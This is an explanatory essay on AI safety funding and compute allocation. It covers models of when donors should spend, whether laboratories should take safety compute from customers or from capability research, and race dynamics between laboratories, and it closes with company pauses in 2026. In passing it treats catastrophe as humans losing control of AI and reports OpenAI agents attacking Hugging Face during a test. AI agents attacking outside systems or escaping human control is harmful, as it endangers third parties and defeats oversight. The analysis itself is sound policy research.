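Money a donor saves can grow, but it is no use if it arrives after the danger. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate the best balance between spending and saving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year splits it between research, influence over AI developers and savings.

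Research builds up over time, with diminishing returns to each year's spending:

research gained in a year = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The exponent of 0.3 is a simple way to represent absorptive capacity. It means that a tenfold increase in one year's budget only doubles the research it buys. If we ignore interest and lost knowledge, $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion spent in one year. If AGI arrives after two years, the two plans will have bought about the same amount.

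Influence works in a similar way but fades faster, losing half its value in about 2.8 years. Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S*, which determines the chance that AGI goes well:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness helps a great deal near *S₀* but little well below or above it. A harder problem has a higher *S₀*, and *l* sets how steep the middle of the curve is. The funder chooses the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the years when AGI might arrive.

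Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder started with $4 billion, that the money grew by 20 percent a year at first and 8.5 percent later, and that success became 2 percent less valuable with each year of waiting. These are the average shares of its money that the funder should have spent each year until 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
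| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The dates are medians, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard cases in different places. Donors were spending 1 to 3 percent a year at the time, less than the lowest figure in the table. If the problem is hard, the funder has to hurry to reach the steep part of the curve when AGI is near, but can save until it has enough money to get there when AGI is far away.

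Having more money also makes faster spending worthwhile. When the funder starts with ten times as much, its score, which is close to a probability of success, roughly doubles from 0.32 to 0.67.

The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". A reader in the forum discussion thought the 2 percent yearly discount was far too high if it stood only for dangers other than AI, and found it strange that spending peaked after the year when AGI was most likely to arrive. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even if AGI is expected soon. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model gets nothing from money left over after AGI arrives, which probably pushes their spending rates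 up.

The estimate of available money, published in October 2022, was soon out of date. More than half of the wealth it included belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed a few weeks later.

The recommended spending rates are also hard to reach with today's staff. If a tenth of the $370 billion in AI wealth were set aside for safety, spending 30 percent of that tenth in a year would take $11 billion, almost 25 times what the 45 evaluators in the earlier example could handle. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a shortage of people to vet projects was already holding funders back and that grants could ease the shortage over time, but their model keeps the returns to spending fixed.

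### Waiting for cheaper labour

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for donors saving most of their money until an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve AI very quickly. Donors who invest in AI beforehand might multiply their money 10 to 100 times, then spend it on AI workers they don't have to recruit or train.

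High returns help a donor less if other donors get them too. Suppose a donor's $100 million investment grows to $1 billion, but other donors' AI shares also soar and yearly spending on safety rises 20-fold. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, the $1 billion does half as much good as the $100 million would have done at the start. MacAskill and Davidson consider this crowding out, along with the chance that donors' values will change while they wait. MacAskill also worries that people may have to learn how to give on a large scale through years of practice, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

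Cheap AI labour also weakens the usual argument for growing a field early. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast could change its values or make it more likely to collapse. Suppose training a researcher costs $200,000 and the researcher then works for eight years, which comes to $25,000 per year of work. If AI can do the same job after two years, the cost rises to $100,000 per year. But a researcher who can supervise 20 agents and spot their mistakes becomes more valuable as agents get cheaper.

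Some work can't wait for AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of safety researchers in China, which would probably take a long time. Training grant evaluators and developing reliable tests also take time, and AI researchers will need both. Until the lock-ups on Anthropic shares end, funders that already have cash will have to pay for much of this preparation. Alexander Berger told Asterisk that these funders should probably spend faster now, partly to build organisations that can use the new money when it comes.

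## Choosing which use of computing power pays for safety

A laboratory with good safety projects and enough researchers to run them, human or automated, still has to decide where to get the chips. Taking them from customers means less service now, while taking them from capability research delays better models for everyone.

Gan compares the two by how much danger each removes for a given loss to customers. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of the output. Readers can confirm the simpler results below with a calculator.

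### The laboratory and its regulator

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. A laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers, and gets through the period in 18 months. In the model, a catastrophe means that humans permanently lose control of AI. If the laboratory reaches the end without a catastrophe, Gan assumes that the danger is over and capability research stops, which frees half of the chips.

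A regulator chooses the shares for capability research (*x*), safety (*s*) and customers (*i*), which have to use up all the compute:

x + s + i = 1

The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent, or about 2.1 months' worth, of the services they would get during the takeoff period at full speed. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

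Gan assumes a single laboratory that obeys a regulator who can see what every chip is doing. A real laboratory has competitors who react, and it might label capability research as safety work. The results therefore show what a perfectly enforced rule could achieve.

### How fast capability grows

Capability, *F*, goes from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. If *K* is the laboratory's total compute, then:

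progress per month = φ(F) × √(xK)

The term φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of capability. It rises tenfold over the period because stronger models are better at research. Because of the square root, a laboratory with four times the research compute makes progress only twice as fast.

If the laboratory halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, it progresses at 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its former speed at any given date and level of capability. If total compute never grew, the takeoff period would last √2 times as long, or 25.5 months instead of 18, a delay of 7.5 months.

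In Gan's baseline, however, compute doubles every six months, so √K doubles every twelve. The research effort that a full-speed laboratory has accumulated by month *t* is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which reaches 1.83 at month 18. A laboratory with half the research share needs √2 times as long on this scale:

2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2 = 2.59, which gives t = 22.1 months

The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. Taking chips from research therefore causes a shorter delay when compute is growing.

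### What safety compute buys

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

Half of the learning needs no compute of its own, for example because it comes from watching models the laboratory has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. If the laboratory raises that share from 5 to 10 percent, the bracket goes from 1 to ½ + ½ × 1.414 = 1.207, so twice the safety compute produces about a fifth more learning.

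Knowledge then scales down the hazard, which combines state risk and step risk:

hazard = [state risk + step risk × progress per month] × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in knowledge halves the hazard, which takes about eight months at a 5 percent share. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where *H* is the total hazard over that period.

Slower research raises this total by keeping the laboratory at each dangerous level for more months, which adds state risk. It also lowers the total, because the laboratory knows more by the time it reaches each level. In the baseline, the second effect is more than five times as large as the first.

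Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the hazard. Gan took the risk figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40 percent under strict safety rules "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the risk to 40 percent, then worked backwards to the 0.086 in the formula. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the figure would be 0.060. The risk levels below are therefore no more reliable than those example figures. The comparison between using computing power for customers and using it for research is more reliable, because it depends on ratios of hazard and not on the total.

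### What customers give up

Gan values customer services at the square root of model quality times customer compute. Customers who lose half their compute therefore lose 29 percent of the value, since they give up their least important uses first. Each further cut of the same size removes more value than the one before.

The 11.5 percent limit determines how much compute can move from customers to safety. If customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, the value of their services falls to √(35.2/45) = 88.5 percent of what it was. Safety's share can then nearly triple, from 5 to 14.8 percent, without taking compute from research.

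### Customers or capability research?

Suppose the laboratory has already made that change and now wants to move one more percentage point into safety. Taking the point from research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, because it delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up. Taking it from customers has no effect on when models arrive.

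Customers lose out from the delay in two ways, though. Better models arrive later, and so do the chips that capability research gives up at the end. How much the late chips matter depends on whether customers could use them:

| Where the next percentage point comes from | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
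| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the chips freed when the takeoff period ends, their share of computing power jumps to 95 percent. Even a short delay is then expensive, so taking computing power for safety from customers costs less than taking it from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, their share only returns to 45 percent, and taking computing power from research costs less.

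Research becomes the cheaper source when reaching the end would raise the value of customer services by less than 34 percent. Since that value follows a square root, the break-even customer share after completion is:

35.2% × 1.343² = 63.5%

This gives Gan's rule for where extra safety compute should come from. It should come from the compute that serves customers if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. Otherwise, it should come from research compute too.

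For example, suppose customers could never use more than 45 percent of the computing power. If the shares have to stay constant throughout, the best plan doesn't cut customers' share and reduces research from 50 to 40.7 percent. The takeoff period then ends 1.2 months late, and the chance of catastrophe is 54.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent if the cut comes from customers' share instead.

### When spare chips make delay cheap

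If customers can't use the freed chips, the abundance assumption becomes true after the takeoff period. Half of the laboratory's compute then sits idle, so its shadow price is zero. Slowing research mainly delays better models, because little is lost by waiting another month for chips that would sit idle.

But that surplus comes later. During the takeoff period every chip is busy, and the table shows that each percentage point of compute used for safety still reduces customers' services by 0.37 units. Expecting idle chips later is a reason to think little would be lost by delay, but it doesn't imply that safety compute takes nothing from customers during the takeoff.

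The cost of delay also depends on why customers can't use the chips. They may find new uses only after the finished models arrive, and take 6 to 24 months to do it. Reaching the end of the takeoff period a month sooner would then bring that whole expansion forward by a month, so delay would cost more than if customers could use the chips immediately. Delay costs much less if customers simply need time regardless of which models are available, perhaps because companies have to rebuild their software. In the baseline, research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety if customers would need more than about 53 months from the start of the takeoff period to be able to use all the compute. Anyone who argues for slower development because chips will be plentiful therefore has to say which of these they expect.

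Growing compute can also free chips for safety if a laboratory accepts getting its models later. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a laboratory can repeat an earlier pace of progress with a smaller share of a larger stock. Suppose compute doubles every six months and a laboratory working at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for research. If it stays six months behind that schedule, it needs only 25 percent for research and could put the freed 25 percent into safety.

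This still makes customers wait. In an extreme version, where safety research gets all the compute that capability research doesn't need, customers get no services for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Few companies could survive two years without customers, so the five-year figure makes the plan look much more practical than it is.

### What moves the threshold

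The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on several assumptions. If it rises above 95 percent, the computing power for safety should come from other research, however much customers can use, because safety research keeps 5 percent and leaves at most 95 percent for customers.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 63.5% |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
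| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Progress responds less to compute (exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% |
| Progress responds fully to compute (exponent of 1) | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra customer compute loses value faster (exponent of 0.25) | 239.9% |
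| Extra customer compute loses value more slowly (exponent of 0.75) | 42.9% |

The threshold rises with the research share because losing one percentage point barely affects a laboratory that does a lot of research. It also rises if most safety learning needs no compute, because extra chips then add little to safety knowledge, while a delay gives all of the learning more time.

If safety research is very unproductive, slowing development mostly prolongs the danger without teaching us much. The computing power for safety should then come from customers' share, even if customers couldn't use any of the freed chips.

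A regulator willing to impose larger losses on customers should rely on them less for each additional unit of safety, because customers who have already given up most of their compute value the rest very highly. In the baseline, once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from research sacrifices less value under any conditions than taking more from customers.

The threshold depends little on how long the takeoff period lasts or whether danger continues afterward. It stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months, and rises to 66 percent at most if danger continues.

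The weakest of the important assumptions is probably the square root used for customer services. If customers pay what the last unit of compute is worth to them, an exponent of η implies a price elasticity of demand of 1/(1 − η). The square root (η = 0.5) therefore implies an elasticity of 2, but the short-run estimates that Gan cites are only just above 1, which puts η close to zero. At an η of 0.1, the threshold is about 60,000 percent, so research should give up whatever compute customers can use. Customers may respond more to prices over several years, which would lower the threshold. Still, the available evidence supports taking chips from research more strongly than the 63.5 percent figure does.

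Gan reaches the same conclusion for Anthropic by a different route. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing power, the computing power for safety should come from research in all cases. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users, some safety work and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent. In that case, the answer would again depend on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

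### Why it pays to spend early

The timing of safety work matters more than which use of computing power is cut to make room for it, at least when the limit on lost services is small. In every plan below except full speed, customers lose the same 11.5 percent of services, and research keeps its 50 percent share, so no model is delayed.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
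|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety | 75% | 25% |
| Constant 14.8% for safety | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% for safety at first, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Safety share falls in up to twelve steps | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Spending early lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points more than a constant share does. Letting the regulator cut research as well lowers it by less than one more point. Gan found the stepped plans by numerical search, so slightly better ones may exist.

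In the plan with a single change, the early period lasts about 12 of the 18 months, until capability reaches 0.3 and the laboratory cuts safety back to 5 percent. Progress is slow during this period because the models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips. The remaining 70 percent of the capability gain comes in the last six months, along with about 88 percent of the full-speed hazard.

The benefit of having the knowledge ready by month 12 can be worked out from the learning formula. With 25.8 percent of compute, safety research learns 1.64 times as fast as at full speed:

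extra knowledge by month 12 = 0.64 × 0.086 × 12 = 0.66

This cuts every later hazard by 48 percent. A constant 14.8 percent share cuts the hazard by only 31 percent at month 12 and 43 percent by month 18.

Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers. Total compute grows eightfold over 18 months, so 1% of it at the start is an eighth as many chips as 1% at the end, and the early chips run weaker models.

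This second advantage assumes, questionably, that safety learning depends on the share of compute used for it rather than the number of chips. In the model, a laboratory learns as much from using 10 percent of a small stock of chips as from using 10 percent of a stock eight times larger. If learning instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, safety work would become more productive as the laboratory grew. Growth in compute would then no longer be a reason to do safety work early, though having the knowledge before most of the danger arrives would still help.

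The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff period is the most valuable because smarter AI systems can help make their successors safe. The same could be true of safety compute, which would be a reason to save it for later. In Gan's model, raising safety compute relative to customer compute over time could make sense only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the period. Gan tested a threefold rise in productivity, which falls just short.

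However, the baseline assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research no more productive. That difference is hard to justify because agents can already do some safety research faster than people. If AI helped both kinds of research equally, productivity would rise well beyond 3.2-fold, and the case for spending early could fail. That case is most convincing for work that AI can't yet speed up much, such as deciding what a safe system should do and building tests for it.

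When the regulator allows much larger losses, it also matters which use of computing power is cut. Suppose customers may lose 69 percent of their services. If the regulator can cut only those services, the best plan Gan found leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If it can also cut research, the risk falls to 21 percent when customers can use all the freed chips and to 14.5 percent when they can use none. Most of the cuts to research come at the start, because an early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later level of capability.

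### Should a richer society do more later?

Earlier economic models imply the opposite, that safety spending should rise over time. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) studies an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Jones found that as people get richer, they may choose safety over faster growth. Aschenbrenner sums this up as "safety is a luxury good" in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* on For Our Posterity.

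The reason is the same as in Jones's first AI model, where survival matters more to people as they get richer. If the risk aversion measure θ is 2, then:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = constant × consumption − 1

Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, which makes the first term on the right equal to 7. When consumption doubles, that term becomes 14, and a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption. Because each year of consumption is also twice as large, the dollar value of a year of life more than quadruples.

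Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2019 and 2020, in early versions of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that he wrote alone. The hazard there depends on how much a whole society consumes and how much safety it produces:

hazard = constant × consumption^a ÷ safety^b

If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(a − b). If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.5, each doubling raises the hazard by 41 percent. A society that kept the same share of its workers in safety would face more danger every year until a catastrophe happened. The hazard can fall again, as in the Kuznets curve, only if people move more workers and scientists into safety as they get richer. Even that shift may not prevent a catastrophe if danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research has sharply diminishing returns.

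Gan gets a different answer partly because the regulator's limit counts a unit of customer services equally in month 1 and month 18. In the growth models, people who already have plenty of services hardly miss a few, so sacrifices get easier over time. In Gan's baseline, the danger also ends when the takeoff period does, so safety knowledge gained the day before protects almost nothing, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model there is always more danger ahead.

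Both recommendations could be right, because they cover very different lengths of time. A country might reasonably raise its safety spending over several generations as it gets richer, and still want most of the safety work for a dangerous 18-month period done in the first 12 months. The growth models are a poor guide to that shorter period, because most of the danger would have passed by the time the country got richer. But if AI stayed dangerous for decades, the growth models would be more useful than Gan's baseline.

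### Choosing before anyone knows how safety research works

A regulator might have to set the shares before learning how productive safety research is. To test how much this matters, Gan tried 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research was less productive or its results stopped working on stronger AI models. In others, danger continued after the takeoff period, or safety work also made AI more capable. The regulator had to choose one set of constant shares for all 13.

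Not knowing how well safety research would work added very little risk in the ten versions where safety work didn't advance capability. With the 11.5 percent limit, the chosen shares brought risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest level a fully informed regulator could have reached with constant shares. The regulator knows in advance what customers will lose under each plan, since that doesn't depend on whether the safety research succeeds. The best plan also stays nearly the same, because spending as much as the limit allows makes sense whether safety research is fairly or very productive.

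The exceptions were the versions in which a unit of safety compute advanced capability a fifth as much as a unit of research compute. In those versions, more safety work brought better models sooner, so customers lost less and the regulator could have set a larger safety share. A regulator that didn't realise this did up to 5.9 percentage points worse. A regulator with money for only one investigation would therefore do better to find out whether safety projects also improve capability than to measure exactly how productive they are.

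Even the best available split of computing power may do little good. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 97.9 percent at full speed to 96.8 percent. In the baseline, almost the same plan lowers it by about 17 percentage points, and customers lose the same amount in both cases.

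## Allowing for competitors

The laboratory in Gan's earlier model had a regulator and no rivals. With rivals, a laboratory with plenty of compute may still spend too little on safety. Its profits depend on how its AI models compare with other companies', so extra chips don't improve its position if everyone else gets them too. It also keeps all the profit from arriving first, while the harm from a catastrophe falls mostly on other people.

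### Two laboratories with equal budgets

Suppose laboratories A and B each have 100 units of compute to divide between safety and capability research. The winner gets a prize, and the chance of winning depends on relative effort:

A's chance of winning = A's capability compute ÷ (A's + B's capability compute)

Either laboratory can cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize for both. More capable systems need more safety work, so each laboratory's odds of avoiding one depend on how it splits its budget:

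odds of no catastrophe = 36 × safety compute ÷ capability compute

The 36 is arbitrary and was chosen to give round numbers. If each laboratory spends 20 units on safety and 80 on capability, the odds are 9 to 1 against it causing a catastrophe, which is a 10 percent chance that it does. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. If the prize is worth 100, A can expect 0.5 × 0.81 × 100 = 40.5.

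| A's safety share | B's safety share | Chance of no catastrophe | A's chance of winning | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 81% | 50% | 40.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 86% | 43% | 37.0 |
| 20% | 40% | 86% | 57% | 49.4 |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 50% | 46.1 |

Both laboratories would be better off if both chose 40 percent than if both chose 20 percent. But each does better with 20 percent than with 40, whatever the other does. When one chooses 20 percent, the other can't do better than 20 percent either. Both choosing 20 percent is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

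If both budgets double, each laboratory spends 40 units on safety and 160 on capability. Its chance of winning is still 50 percent, and its odds are still 9 to 1. Twice as much compute goes to safety, but the safety share is still 20 percent and the chance of catastrophe is still 19 percent.

Doubling only A's budget barely lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 19.0 to 18.8 percent. A can be more cautious and raises its safety share to about 24 percent, but B has fallen behind and cuts its share to about 18 percent.

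The example assumes that extra capability compute adds danger exactly as fast as extra safety compute removes it. If danger grew with the square root of capability compute, doubling both budgets, which keeps safety's share at 20 percent, would lower the risk from 19 to 14 percent. If danger grew with capability compute to the power of 1.5, the same doubling would raise the risk to 25 percent.

### Cheaper chips and subsidies

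Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a more general version of this race. Their developers buy as much compute as they want at a given price, and a catastrophe costs them money as well as the prize. Performance and safety follow two formulas:

performance = B × (capability compute)^β

odds of no catastrophe = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponent θ (theta, unrelated to the measure of risk aversion) sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful.

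These equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer. The program starts with a guess at what each developer spends, then repeatedly calculates each one's best response to the others' previous choices until nobody's spending changes. They checked each conclusion at many combinations of assumptions, so the conclusions are well tested but not proven.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a catastrophe more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is θ = 1. Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is mildly encouraging, but it provides little evidence about agents that might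 work against their instructions.

A government or cloud provider could also sell compute to one developer at a discount. A large enough subsidy makes a catastrophe very unlikely, because the other developers can hardly compete and the recipient can focus on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger. The large subsidy works only if developers value powerful AI solely as a way to win, because a company that wanted better models for their own sake would keep making them more powerful after its rivals had given up.

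A subsidy can do more good when it goes to the less careful of two developers. Jensen and colleagues tested this with two developers who were equally good at safety work, one of which estimated its safety productivity correctly while the other overestimated it. When the second developer thought safety was trivially easy, subsidising the careful one was better, since its rival would have used cheap chips mostly to improve performance. When the second developer was only somewhat too optimistic, subsidising it could do more good.

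Jensen and colleagues explain this most fully for developers who differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. If the careful developer gets cheap compute, its rival falls behind and cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for that. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure to cut back, and the careful developer won't give up much safety to catch up.

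The case for subsidising a much more careful developer holds only if the winner alone can cause a catastrophe. That assumption has looked doubtful since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. One of the models was a research system OpenAI never intended to release. A donor who wants to give a favourite laboratory cheap chips therefore has to consider how its competitors will react, even those that seem unlikely to win.

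### More companies, more speed

The number of competitors can determine whether plentiful compute makes AI safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number of firms, the additional resources can go to safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

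Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them anyway. Suppose four companies' race has a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every company 50, including those that stay out. A fifth company would have a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 100 if all went well. If joining doesn't add to the danger, it is worth:

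0.6 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = −8

Staying out is worth −20, so the company joins.

In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. The main danger came from having at least two competitors, and adding more made everyone less reckless. Players in that model choose a level of activity instead of dividing a budget, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. A regulator shouldn't use either model as grounds for breaking up or merging AI companies.

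*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts several laboratories into the takeoff model from the previous section. Each keeps 5 percent of its compute for safety and chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. With *N* laboratories, the answer is:

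required fall in hazard = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the companies have at stake. For three laboratories, the formula gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month. If one rule bound all three, a fall of 0.25 percent a month would be enough. The figure is higher in a race because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds and also hopes to take the prize from the others.

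| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
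| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan chose κ to produce the first row, so that row isn't evidence that laboratories race this fast. The 69-month plan is hard to believe because it assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold, while capability research gets almost none of it. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that. The 30-month row is a better guide to what a rule might achieve. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so coordination can reduce the risk by at most 21 percentage points, rather than 69.

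Competitors also undo part of what safety spending achieves. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the share used for capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent. When safety research is made more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

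Publishing every capability finding immediately would, in theory, slow the race as much as the common rule does, because nobody could get ahead and so nobody would have a reason to hurry. But companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the published findings too.

### Could rivals slow down together?

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate whatever they do. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits.

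Let α be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the hazard that firms face if they race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety still is.

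If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of top speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Charitable funding for safety research could therefore do some good beyond a grant's direct results, by making it easier for companies to hold back voluntarily.

Between the limits, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but a firm that slows down alone while its rival is determined to race loses its lead. Restraint can last if each firm expects that breaking the truce would make the other start racing immediately. Secrecy weakens that threat by delaying the rival's response. If a firm's progress stays hidden for six months and the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators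 working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

In all three 2026 models, companies can end up in a race that leaves them worse off than a joint slowdown would. The models differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution makes rivals slow down too. In Gan's baseline, if one laboratory cuts capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would achieve.

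Whether a high risk slows competitors depends on whether one company can make the world safer by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses removes danger for both firms until its rival catches up, so a high risk encourages restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, and it cancels out of each side's decision about when to move, so even a very high risk slows neither side. The other important assumption is whether money can buy safety. It can in the models of Jensen and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can become safer only by waiting.

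People in a simple race game behaved much like laboratory B after its rival got more compute. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe move, as did seeing their opponent take risks. Company managers may feel the same pressure, although a company has more to lose than a player in an experiment.

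### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less responsible ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

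In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work over the next two months:

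| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research on an unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack | No end date announced |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests with outside groups, and riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
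| September | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the Associated Press reported the September pause. Neither company has said what it lost by pausing. They probably lost little in August, since other experiments could use the chips and OpenAI still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, giving up the features they would have built.

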